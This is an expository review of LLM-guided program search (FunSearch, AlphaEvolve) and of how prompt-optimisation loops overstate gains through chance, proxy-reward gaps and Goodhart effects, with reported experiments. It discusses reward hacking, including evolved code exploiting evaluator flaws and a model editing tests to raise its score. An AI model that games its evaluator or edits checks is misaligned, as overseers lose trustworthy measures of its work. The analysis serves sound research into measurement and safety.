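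FunSearch also improved the lower bound on the *capacity*, a number *C* such that the largest cap set grows roughly like *C*<sup>*n*</sup>. A set of 512 vectors with eight features shows that *C* is at least 512<sup>1/8</sup>, or about 2.181, which is weaker than the bound of 2.2180 that mathematicians had already proved. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore searched for *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into much larger ones. The first search raised the bound to 2.2184.

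The researchers then read the winning function and noticed that it treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within a group left the admissible set unchanged. They restricted the next search to sets with this kind of symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202. According to a first-person account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the smaller search space quickly yielded much larger sets. More than four-fifths of the total rise came after people had read the program. Each run was unsupervised, but people reviewed the results and redesigned the search between runs. *X-evolve* has since raised the bound slightly, to 2.2203. The best upper bound that Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite is 2.756, so the true capacity could be much higher.

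The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports tests of which parts of FunSearch matter, using a symmetric admissible set of 3,003 vectors as the target. The full system found it in two of five runs. With one example in the prompt instead of two, it succeeded once in five. It never succeeded with a single island, without the skeleton, or when the prompt always contained the original function. There were too few successes to rank the components, but the average set sizes suggest that the skeleton and the evolving examples matter most. The language model was also important, since no run came within 240 vectors of the target when random code edits replaced it, even after more than 50 million programs.

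### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve extends FunSearch's method from single functions to whole programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch typically changed 10 to 20 lines of Python and needed millions of model samples, whereas AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. AlphaEvolve uses two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

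The user places special comments before and after each block of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The code outside these *marked blocks* is fixed and serves as the skeleton. The proposer returns a list of edits, each giving the exact lines to replace and the new lines, and AlphaEvolve applies them to make a new program. The markers prevent these edits from changing the evaluator's code, but the evolved code can still produce output that exploits a flaw in the evaluator.

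Novikov and colleagues give an example prompt for a program that classifies images. The prompt shows an earlier version of the program with 79.6 per cent accuracy, then the current version with 86.2 per cent, and asks for an improvement. The proposer explains that the network could be larger and should have more protection against overfitting. Its edits increase the number of network blocks from three to six and change the training algorithm. Unlike FunSearch's prompts, this one includes the scores. Users can also add equations, research papers or the output of earlier programs to the prompt. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the commercial version shows the proposer only the marked block by default, although the documentation recommends including the surrounding code for complex structural reasoning.

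The evaluator can return several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when they cared about only one score. They suggest this may be because programs that excel in different ways give the proposer more varied examples. AlphaEvolve's database also encourages variety by combining islands with an approach based on *MAP-Elites*, an algorithm that sorts candidates into categories by their characteristics and keeps the best in each.

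Evaluation can run in stages, starting with small tests and continuing only with programs that pass them. A full evaluation can take about 100 hours of computing. If a one-hour test eliminated nine in ten candidates, evaluating 1,000 would take 11,000 hours instead of 100,000. However, an early test may reject a program that would have done well on the full problem.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator can include a separate model call to grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as a program's simplicity. AlphaEvolve adds this grade to the other scores or uses it to reject programs. Novikov and colleagues did not optimise AlphaEvolve for this kind of evaluation, and their main results rely on running code.

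AlphaEvolve can also evolve part of its own prompt. In an extra step, the model suggests instructions and context for later requests, and these suggestions evolve alongside the programs in a separate database. Like Promptbreeder's mutation prompts, they guide how the model proposes new candidates. A poor instruction can waste attempts, but an exact check will still reject any invalid program that results.

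Novikov and colleagues tested the design by removing one component at a time on a matrix-multiplication task. In separate tests, they stopped reusing earlier programs, left out the problem-specific context, switched off prompt evolution, allowed changes to only one function, or used a single small model. They repeated the first two changes on the *kissing number* problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. They conclude that every component contributes significantly. Their performance curves average three runs per setting, which can reveal large effects but cannot reliably rank the components. They did not test the effect of removing the multiple scores, the staged evaluation or the islands.

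### A matrix multiplication method with 48 steps

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of 16 numbers) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case. The saving grows with size because a program can divide a large matrix into blocks and use the method at every level. The work for an *n*×*n* matrix then grows like *n*<sup>2.792</sup>, compared with *n*<sup>2.807</sup> with Strassen's method.

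AlphaEvolve found this method by writing a program to search for it. Any such method corresponds to a way of writing a 16×16×16 table of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one term per multiplication, so the program searches for short sums by repeatedly adjusting numbers. To score each version of the program, the evaluator ran it from several random starting points and recorded the fewest terms it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded every entry to a whole or half number so that an approximate answer would not count as correct. The successful program was the product of 15 mutations.

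The share of starting points that succeed only estimates how reliable the search program is, and a lucky sample can inflate it. Checking the 48-term sum doesn't depend on a sample, because anyone can add up its terms and compare all 4,096 entries with the table they should produce.

Others have since matched the count, though not independently. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs only rational numbers, so it can multiply ordinary matrices without complex arithmetic. They also note that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve, which complicates the claim by Novikov and colleagues that theirs was the first. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*,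 present another 48-multiplication variant that is less affected by rounding errors. Both papers were revised in July 2026, and the only lower count they mention is 47, a result older than AlphaEvolve for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20 per cent. In 11 dimensions, for example, it raised the number of spheres known to fit around a central one from 592 to 593.

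### Open versions

Several teams have built similar open systems. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes OpenEvolve, which keeps an archive of varied programs, moves some of them between islands, and shows the proposer a parent program along with others for inspiration. By default, OpenEvolve and similar systems write each candidate in a single model request. AgenticEvolve instead uses an agent that runs its own experiments between formal evaluations.

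*CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In a fairer comparison, under equal conditions, it outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which presents a new implementation of FunSearch, notes that a model trained after FunSearch's publication may have seen the record-breaking program. If such a model produces a cap set of size 512, the set is still valid, but it is weak evidence that the model can discover new ones.

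### Exact and inexact evaluators

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both worked on practical problems as well as mathematical ones. Their evaluators differ in how much a high score establishes.

| Task | Score during the search | Further check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sets (FunSearch) | Size of a set that the skeleton keeps valid | Test of every pair | 512 vectors, up from 496 |
| Packing items into bins (FunSearch) | Excess bins on generated examples | Separate test examples | 5.30% excess on one benchmark, against 5.81% for the usual "best fit" rule |
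| Assigning jobs in Google's data centres (AlphaEvolve) | Performance in a simulator using past workloads | Unseen workloads, then measurement in use | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
| Dividing up large matrix multiplications (AlphaEvolve) | Running time on Google's AI chips | Matrix sizes not used in the search | 23% average speed-up |
| Core of the attention calculation in a language model (AlphaEvolve) | Running time, with outputs compared on random inputs | Expert confirmation for all inputs | 32% speed-up |

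The cap set check tests every triple, so it covers the whole claim, and repeating it gives the same answer. The bin-packing evaluator also counts exactly, but only for the examples it is run on, while a user needs a rule that works on future deliveries. Chance can therefore inflate the score, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tested the chosen rule on separate examples. Its advantage over best fit was larger on a benchmark with more items, where it used 2.47 per cent excess bins against 4.94 per cent for best fit. These results support using the rule for similar collections of items, but a warehouse with a very different mix would need a new test.

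A timing test adds another source of error, because the same code can take different times to run depending on the machine and what else it is doing. The test also measures only speed, so something else has to ensure that the answer is right. In the matrix task, AlphaEvolve could change only how the chip divided the work, so a bad change could slow the calculation but not alter the result.

In the attention task, AlphaEvolve could rewrite the calculation itself, so its developers compared each version with the original on random inputs. Such tests can miss rare errors. A program that is wrong on one input in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Selection can make this worse, because skipping a rarely needed step may make the program faster and raise its score. The experts confirmed that AlphaEvolve's program was correct for all inputs, which the random tests could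 not guarantee.

A simulator can be wrong about the system it represents. A scheduling rule might score well, even on new workloads, because the simulator leaves out an overhead that occurs in real data centres. Novikov and colleagues therefore had good reason to measure the rule again after deployment. They also limited the harm it could do, since it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found capable of running the job. A judge's grade gives an even weaker guarantee, because a quality such as simplicity may have no agreed definition to check the grade against.

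An exact check may not be enough to guide the search. A proof checker, for example, may return only "valid" or "invalid", which doesn't show which failed attempts came closest. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope for this reason. Cap sets suit the method better because a set of 480 vectors is clearly better than one of 450, even though neither breaks the record.

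An exact check also guarantees only the property that somebody wrote down. If the cap set evaluator counted vectors without checking for forbidden triples, it would give its highest score to the set of all 6,561 vectors. Real omissions are usually harder to spot. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. But a sceptical reader can test a published cap set with a new checker a few lines long, which is far easier to write than a second simulator of Google's data centres.

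## Theory: why a rising score can mislead

The score from an exact check on a cap set doesn't depend on luck, but most prompt loops score their candidates on a sample of items. When a loop keeps the candidate with the highest of several scores, that candidate's true performance is usually worse than its score. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the item's value.

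### The best of several noisy scores

Hu and Tang model a single round of a loop. The proposer writes *K* rewrites of the incumbent, and the loop scores them all on the same *n* items and picks the best. Each rewrite has a true effect, the change in accuracy it would produce over unlimited items. The true effects vary around an average μ with standard deviation *s*. The measured effects vary more, because each rewrite is also lucky or unlucky on these particular items. The model treats both kinds of variation as independent and normally distributed (following a bell curve), so their variances add:

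σ² = *s*² + *v*<sub>c</sub>/*n*.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, and *v*<sub>c</sub> is the candidate noise per item, which is half the variance of the difference between two rewrites' results on one item. If two equally good rewrites get different results on one item in ten, the variance is 0.10 and *v*<sub>c</sub> is 0.05.

The overstatement then follows in three steps.

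1. The highest of *K* draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean. κ is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. The best-scoring rewrite therefore appears to beat the average rewrite by σκ.
2. Real differences between rewrites account for a share *h*² = *s*²/σ² of the variance in measured effects. With normal distributions, the same share of a measured advantage is real on average, so the winner's true advantage is *h*²σκ.
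3. The remainder, (1 − *h*²)σκ, is luck.

Animal breeders use the same calculation. If they breed only from their heaviest animals, the next generation inherits a fraction, *h*², of the extra weight.

The last expression also gives the amount by which the winner's gain over the incumbent is overstated on average, but only if the selection set is *fresh*, meaning that no earlier decision has used its items. The incumbent may score too low on these items by chance, which would make every rewrite's gain look larger by the same amount. On fresh items, such errors average out to zero.

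Suppose a loop produces four rewrites per round, their true effects have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and *v*<sub>c</sub> is 0.05. The table gives all results except *h*² in percentage points.

| Selection items | σ | *h*² | Measured advantage over the average rewrite | True advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.3 | 0.22 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 64 | 4.1 | 0.54 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
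| 256 | 3.3 | 0.82 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

With 16 items, more than three-quarters of the winner's apparent advantage is luck. Choosing from 16 rewrites instead of four would raise the winner's true advantage to 2.5 points and the overstatement to 8.7 points. A wider search finds better rewrites but overstates the gain by more.

The true advantage in the table is relative to the average rewrite, which may be worse than the incumbent. Suppose the average rewrite is 5 points worse, which is within the range that Hu and Tang measured after the first round. With 16 items, the highest-scoring of four rewrites would then score 1.5 points higher than the incumbent on average, but would actually be 3.5 points worse. With 256 items, it would score 1.6 points lower on average, and a greedy loop would usually reject it.

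Keeping only the rewrites that appear to be improvements adds a further bias. Suppose a rewrite is worse by one standard error, the typical size of the measurement error. Its measured effect is right on average, and a greedy loop rejects it 84 per cent of the time. In the other 16 per cent of cases, the measurement is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors, so the loop logs the harmful change as an average gain of about half a standard error.

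If the candidates' errors are independent, accepting the best rewrite only when its measured gain exceeds −μ*v*<sub>c</sub>/(*ns*²) maximises the expected true gain in one round. In the example where the average rewrite is 5 points worse, this threshold is 17 points with 16 items and 1 point with 256. With 16 items, a rewrite would therefore need three more right answers to be accepted, whereas a greedy rule requires only one. Setting the threshold requires values for μ and *s*, and the rule does not account for how a change affects later rounds.

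The model is approximate because a score on 16 items can move only in steps of 6.25 points, and a few disastrous rewrites can make the distribution of true effects far from normal. Hu and Tang also note that a generator whose answers vary from run to run adds noise that their basic formula leaves out.

### Getting worse while reporting gains

Hu and Tang apply the model to a loop that can no longer produce useful rewrites. Every rewrite does the same small amount of harm, so *s* is zero and μ is negative. The loop draws a fresh selection set each round and accepts a rewrite whenever chance raises its score by more than the harm lowers it. If this happens with probability *p*, true performance falls by an average of *p*|μ| per round, even though the loop measures a gain for every rewrite it accepts.

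Suppose each rewrite is 2 points worse than the incumbent and the candidate noise is the same as before, ignoring the error that the rewrites share. With four rewrites and 16 items, the loop accepts a rewrite in 83 per cent of rounds and loses about 1.7 points per round. If it tests only one rewrite per round, the acceptance rate falls to 36 per cent because there are fewer chances of a lucky score. With four rewrites and 256 items, the rate is 27 per cent and the loss is about half a point per round.

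The incumbent's scores on successive fresh sets would fall on average, so comparing them would reveal the decline, but adding up the reported gains would hide it.

Most loops reuse one selection set. If scores are repeatable, a greedy loop's logged score can then never fall, so the log won't show a decline in true performance. But reusing the set may also make the loop less likely to accept harmful changes. In the earlier shop example, the incumbent scored 70 per cent on the 20 selection messages and 63 per cent on held-out ones. A rewrite that is truly 3 points better and has average luck would score about 66 per cent on the selection set, so the loop would reject it. Because luck raised the incumbent's score, a rewrite needs a higher score to replace it, which keeps out harmful rewrites as well as modest improvements.

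Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. Its strength depends on how much of the incumbent's luck the rewrites inherit. A rewrite that changes one sentence of the incumbent will probably get most of the same messages right for the same accidental reasons, so it faces little or no extra threshold. The fresh-set model can't predict the net effect. However, the loop always overstates the gain from an accepted change by the amount the incumbent's inflation rises as a result. Over a whole run, it therefore overstates its total gain by the final version's inflation minus the seed's.

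### Guarantees for reused items

Scoring many candidates on one set is fairly safe if someone fixes the list of candidates in advance. By a standard inequality, the chance that one candidate's score on *n* items is off by more than τ is at most 2*e*<sup>−2τ²*n*</sup>. About 1,660 items are therefore enough for the scores of 100 candidates to all fall within 5 points of their true accuracy with 95 per cent probability, and about 2,580 are enough for 10,000 candidates.

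A loop writes its candidates after seeing earlier results, so this calculation no longer applies. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen as if by coin toss. They kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, selected the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them in a vote to predict each label. The predictions were right more than 63 per cent of the time on both sets, although no method could do better than 50 per cent on new data.

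Each attribute correlated only slightly, and by accident, with the holdout labels, but the selection process kept 500 whose correlations were in the right direction. A prompt loop could similarly accumulate sentences that each happened to help with a selection item.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the search can learn from the holdout set. It compares each candidate's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout items. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of candidates it can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them overfit the training set.

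In a prompt loop, the feedback items would be the training set and the selection items the holdout. Ordinary optimisers use the exact selection score every time, so they lack this protection. The formal guarantee also requires a very large holdout. For 100 candidates, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 5 points and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem's formula gives about 55 million items. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't meant to be used directly. In their experiment, looser settings prevented overfitting with 10,000 holdout examples.

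Another of their arguments gives a more practical figure for a simple greedy loop. If the search receives only a few bits of information from the holdout set, it has a limited number of possible outcomes, and the inequality for a fixed list can cover them all. A loop that picks one of four rewrites or none in each of 20 rounds has at most 5<sup>20</sup> possible outcomes, or about 46 bits, provided that the proposer reads failures from a separate pool and receives no other information about the selection items. About 7,200 items would then keep the final inflation below 5 points with 95 per cent probability. With 256 items, the limit rises to about 26 points. These are worst-case limits, and the usual inflation may be far smaller.

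All of these guarantees concern the score the same evaluator would give on unlimited items. If the evaluator is wrong, a loop can satisfy them all and still choose a bad instruction.

### Proxy and true reward

To describe an evaluator's errors, Wahi separates the *true reward* *R*, which measures how well an answer does the task, from the *proxy reward* *R̂*, which is the score that the loop uses. *J* and *Ĵ* are the averages of *R* and *R̂* over all the inputs and answers that a system would produce. The *proxy gap* is *Ĵ* − *J*. Chance and evaluator error then add up:

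selection score − *J* = (selection score − *Ĵ*) + (*Ĵ* − *J*).

The first bracket is inflation by chance, and the second is the proxy gap. Suppose a judge passes 80 per cent of the shop's selection messages and would pass 75 per cent of all messages, but only 63 per cent of all messages are really in the right category. The score is then 17 points too high, with 5 points due to chance and 12 due to the judge. A larger selection set would reduce the error due to chance but not the error due to the judge.

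A rising *Ĵ* with a falling *J* is one sign that a loop has gone too far. An exploit can also raise *Ĵ* without changing *J*, as the judge's preferred vocabulary did in the production case that Wahi cites. In practice nobody observes *R* directly, so researchers estimate it with separate tests or expert review, which have errors of their own.

### Distance from the starting behaviour

Many safeguards for model training limit how far a system's behaviour can move from its starting point. The usual measure is *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two systems give each answer with the same probability. It grows as the new system more often gives answers that the old one rarely gave.

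For best-of-*n* selection, Wahi uses Beirami and colleagues' upper bound on the divergence, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is 0.64 for four samples, 1.84 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. It grows slowly because drawing *n* answers can make any given answer at most *n* times as likely to appear.

A small divergence also limits how much the proxy gap can grow. If the evaluator's errors lie in a range of width *M*, a divergence of *d* can change the gap by at most *M*√(*d*/2). Suppose a judge sometimes gives full marks to a worthless answer but never underrates a good one, so that *M* is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-4 could then widen the gap by up to 0.56, and best-of-16 by up to 0.96. These limits are too loose to be much use, and the length of a prompt gives no comparable bound.

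Wahi also shows with a small counterexample that the more vulnerable of two methods isn't always the one that moves farther. A system initially chooses among three worthless answers with equal probability, and the evaluator wrongly gives the second answer full marks. One method can move the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280. Another can move them only to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of 0.013. The first method moves about 20 times as far, but away from the overrated answer, so its proxy gap falls from 0.33 to 0.15. The second method's gap rises to 0.40.

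If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its worst-case gap is at least as large, but it may not find the behaviour that causes that gap. For example, retraining might in principle reproduce anything that a prompt can elicit, but a prompt search could still find a particular exploit sooner.

In a second example, with five possible answers, the effect of the evaluator's flaw depended on which answers it overrated. When it overrated two rare, poor answers, best-of-*n* raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, but with more samples the reward fell towards 0.10. A restricted method that stood in for prompting ended at 0.60, because it couldn't concentrate entirely on the rare answers. When the evaluator instead overrated a common bad answer, the restricted method cut the true reward to 0.04 while the proxy reached 0.87. The stand-in is a simple formula, so these figures don't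 show how real prompts compare with best-of-*n*, but they do show that restricting a method offers little protection when the evaluator overrates bad answers the model already gives often.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds, which the table illustrates with prompt loops.

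| Effect | Why the score stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also chooses high noise | The loop keeps the rewrite that was luckiest on 20 messages |
| Extremal | The search reaches cases unlike those where the score was accurate | A judge tested on ordinary answers meets extremely long ones |
| Causal | A change affects the score without affecting the goal | Good explanations tend to use certain terms, so the loop adds the terms without improving the explanation |
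| Adversarial | An agent with different goals, or one rewarded for the score, works around it | A model told to raise its test score edits the tests |

Inflation by chance is a regressional effect. Manheim and Garrabrant say such effects are unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them as the easiest kind to correct and recommends Bayesian reasoning for doing so. Multiplying a measured advantage by *h*² is one such correction. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the relationship between the score and the quality it is meant to measure can change sharply in untested cases.

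Reward hacking can involve any of the other three. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example in which longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. This can happen without intent. As Wahi points out, a loop can come to rely on an evaluator's mistakes simply by keeping whatever scores well.

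The division between chance and reward hacking doesn't match the four categories exactly, because an evaluator's errors can also act as regressional noise. A judge may overrate one instruction for no systematic reason. Choosing the highest score favours that instruction, and the same judge will repeat the error when it marks new items. A larger selection set therefore removes only the part of the regressional effect that comes from sampling.

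### Does optimisation have to end in reward hacking?

Some papers argue that reward hacking is inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes it to compressing complex human values into a simple score and then optimising that score hard. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a proof. It assumes that good work has several dimensions, that the evaluator measures only some of them, and that an agent with limited effort responds partly to the evaluator. Under these assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluator doesn't measure.

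The theorem proves that the result falls short of the ideal, but it can still be better than the starting point. Suppose accuracy and clarity matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent starts by spending 0.1 units on accuracy and 0.4 on clarity and wasting another 0.5, for a total quality of 0.95. An evaluator that measures only accuracy might lead it to spend 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on clarity. Clarity suffers, as the theorem predicts, but total quality rises to 1.34, out of a possible 1.41.

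The assumptions also exclude some real tasks. In the search for a record cap set, for example, only the size of a valid set counts, and the evaluator measures it exactly. The argument is more persuasive for agents with many tools, because Wang and Huang assume that many pairs of tools can interact in ways that need their own checks. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so the number of interactions to check could easily grow faster than the number of checks.

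*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for best-of-*n* and similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Only rising and then falling meets the paper's definition of reward hacking, so the theorem does not show that reward hacking is inevitable, despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

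Wahi's simplest objection involves an evaluator that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is wrong, but the evaluator still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. Choosing the highest-scoring instruction is also harmless when the error varies between items, for instance because a judge marks complaints more harshly than other messages, as long as every instruction is tested on the same items.

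Even a judge that ranks individual answers correctly can give the worse instruction a higher average score. Suppose one instruction produces two answers with true rewards of 0.5 each, and another produces two answers with true rewards of 0.9 and 0. The first instruction is better, with an average true reward of 0.50 compared with 0.45. A judge that scores each answer as the square of its true reward still ranks any two answers correctly, but its average score is 0.25 for the first instruction and 0.405 for the second.

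Rare, very large errors are more dangerous than frequent small ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the score as the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top scores, a higher score tends to mean a worse result. A judge that is usually off by a few points but occasionally gives full marks to nonsense could have this problem.

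*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about whether an imperfect score can ever be completely safe. A proxy is *unhackable* if no change in behaviour can raise the average proxy score while lowering the average true reward. When behaviour can vary continuously in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank behaviours exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. When there are finitely many behaviours, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward exists under mild conditions. Prompts of limited length form a finite set, so a safe but imperfect evaluator could exist for them, though the second theorem can't be used to tell whether a particular judge is one.

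Theory can't establish how often real evaluators have errors that a loop will find and exploit, and Wahi says the five-answer example is not evidence of how common such errors are. Hu and Tang's model also needs measurements, but a loop's logs can supply many of them. An evaluator's errors are harder to measure because ordinary testing can easily miss them. If a judge overrates a kind of answer that makes up 1 in 1,000 ordinary answers, a check of 200 has an 82 per cent chance of containing none. But a loop that finds an instruction to produce that kind of answer could make it appear every time.

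## Experiments on how much of a reported gain is real

Researchers can check a loop's reported gain by scoring the prompts in its log on held-out items. The gain is real if the final prompt beats the starting one on those items, and it is as large as reported if the improvement there is close to the one the loop recorded. Whether the gain was worth running the loop for depends on the alternatives, such as writing a prompt by hand or sampling several answers to each question. A single run can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. In one experiment below, an optimiser improved a prompt by 19 points, but the improvement was 39 points when measured by its own scores.

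### Hu and Tang's pre-registered study

Hu and Tang tested their selection model in 336 runs. They pre-registered the study, fixing the design and five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run, which left them less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, which are small by current standards. In the main runs, each model was also its own proposer. The three tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer they call for, out of 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77), and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

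Each loop started from one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the proposer saw four failures from a separate pool and wrote four rewrites. The loop scored the rewrites on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and reused the same set every round. Hu and Tang kept another 600 items per task out of the loop and ran every configuration with eight random seeds. The table shows average results for greedy loops, in percentage points.

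| Generator and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Final inflation, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The final prompt's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The decrease in this gap was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just short of significant on Banking77 (*p* = 0.058).

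The loops produced real gains on TREC with every size of selection set, but none on Banking77 at any size. Even so, the Banking77 loops with 16-item selection sets raised their selection scores by an average of 12.5 points. Someone with only the logs could not have distinguished that increase from the real gains on TREC.

Hu and Tang also expected larger selection sets to produce better prompts. This held on TREC, where the held-out gain was higher with 256 items than with 16, by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 points for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.48). GSM8K was also the noisiest task. The same starting instruction scored from 61.0 to 64.3 per cent depending on how the server batched the requests.

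The hypothesis that greedy loops with 16 items tend to make the prompt worse also failed outright. In three earlier runs, such loops had made the Banking77 prompt 5.4 points worse on average, which looked like the steady decline that the theory allows. In the pre-registered runs, the average loss was 0.6 points, and only four of the eight loops made the prompt worse. A loop can report progress when there is none, but these runs don't establish that it tends to do harm.

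### What the later rounds add

In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, including those the loop rejected, on the held-out items. On TREC, 75 to 100 per cent of first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence seed. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. These figures changed little when a 14-billion-parameter model proposed the rewrites.

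A loop can still make progress when most rewrites are harmful, as long as it rejects enough of them. For the Qwen2.5 models on TREC, the first round supplied 38 to 54 per cent of the final gain, and later rounds supplied the rest. For Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, the first round supplied 90 to 112 per cent of the final gain. The next 19 rounds added nothing on average, and in some settings they lost part of the initial gain.

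These runs also test the selection formula. When Hu and Tang used 16 items to pick the best rewrite in each round, its true advantage over the average rewrite was between 1 and 51 per cent of its measured advantage. The formula predicted this percentage with an average error of 6.4 percentage points, although it needed the held-out results as inputs. In the pre-registered loops, it used estimates from earlier runs instead. It predicted that, with 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first round would be 9.0 points too high, and the observed average was 9.1. The close match is partly luck, because the errors in individual settings were several points and largely cancelled out.

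For changes accepted later, against an incumbent that the loop had already selected, the reported gain exceeded the real gain by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points that the formula gives for a fresh selection set. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because an incumbent with a lucky score is harder to beat. When Hu and Tang drew new selection items every round in one TREC setting, the loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16 but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This comparison is only suggestive, because it used three seeds and the fresh-set runs had fewer usable rewrites, but it is evidence against fresh items as an easy remedy when most rewrites are harmful.

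### Better starting prompts and established optimisers

A one-sentence seed instruction is easy to improve, and many developers start from something better. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from an instruction that Qwen3.5-4B had produced in an earlier run. On TREC, only 5 per cent of rewrites scored higher than that instruction. On Banking77, 45 per cent scored higher, but only 5 per cent of all rewrites gained more than 2 points.

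They also measured GEPA and MIPROv2, with Qwen3.5-4B as the generator and the larger Qwen3.8-27B as the proposer. In the table, the "reported" gain is measured on the selection set and the "real" gain on the 600 held-out items.

| Method and start | Task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop, competent instruction | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
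| Greedy loop, competent instruction | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, one sentence | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, its own earlier prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, its own earlier prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
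| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The GEPA and MIPROv2 figures are averages over five seeds. The greedy-loop figures are averages over eight, but Hu and Tang added the last four after seeing results from the first four, so they treat the combined tests as exploratory. The GEPA rows cover the scores GEPA uses to choose a prompt, so they don't cast doubt on the gains Agrawal and colleagues published, which came from separate test sets.

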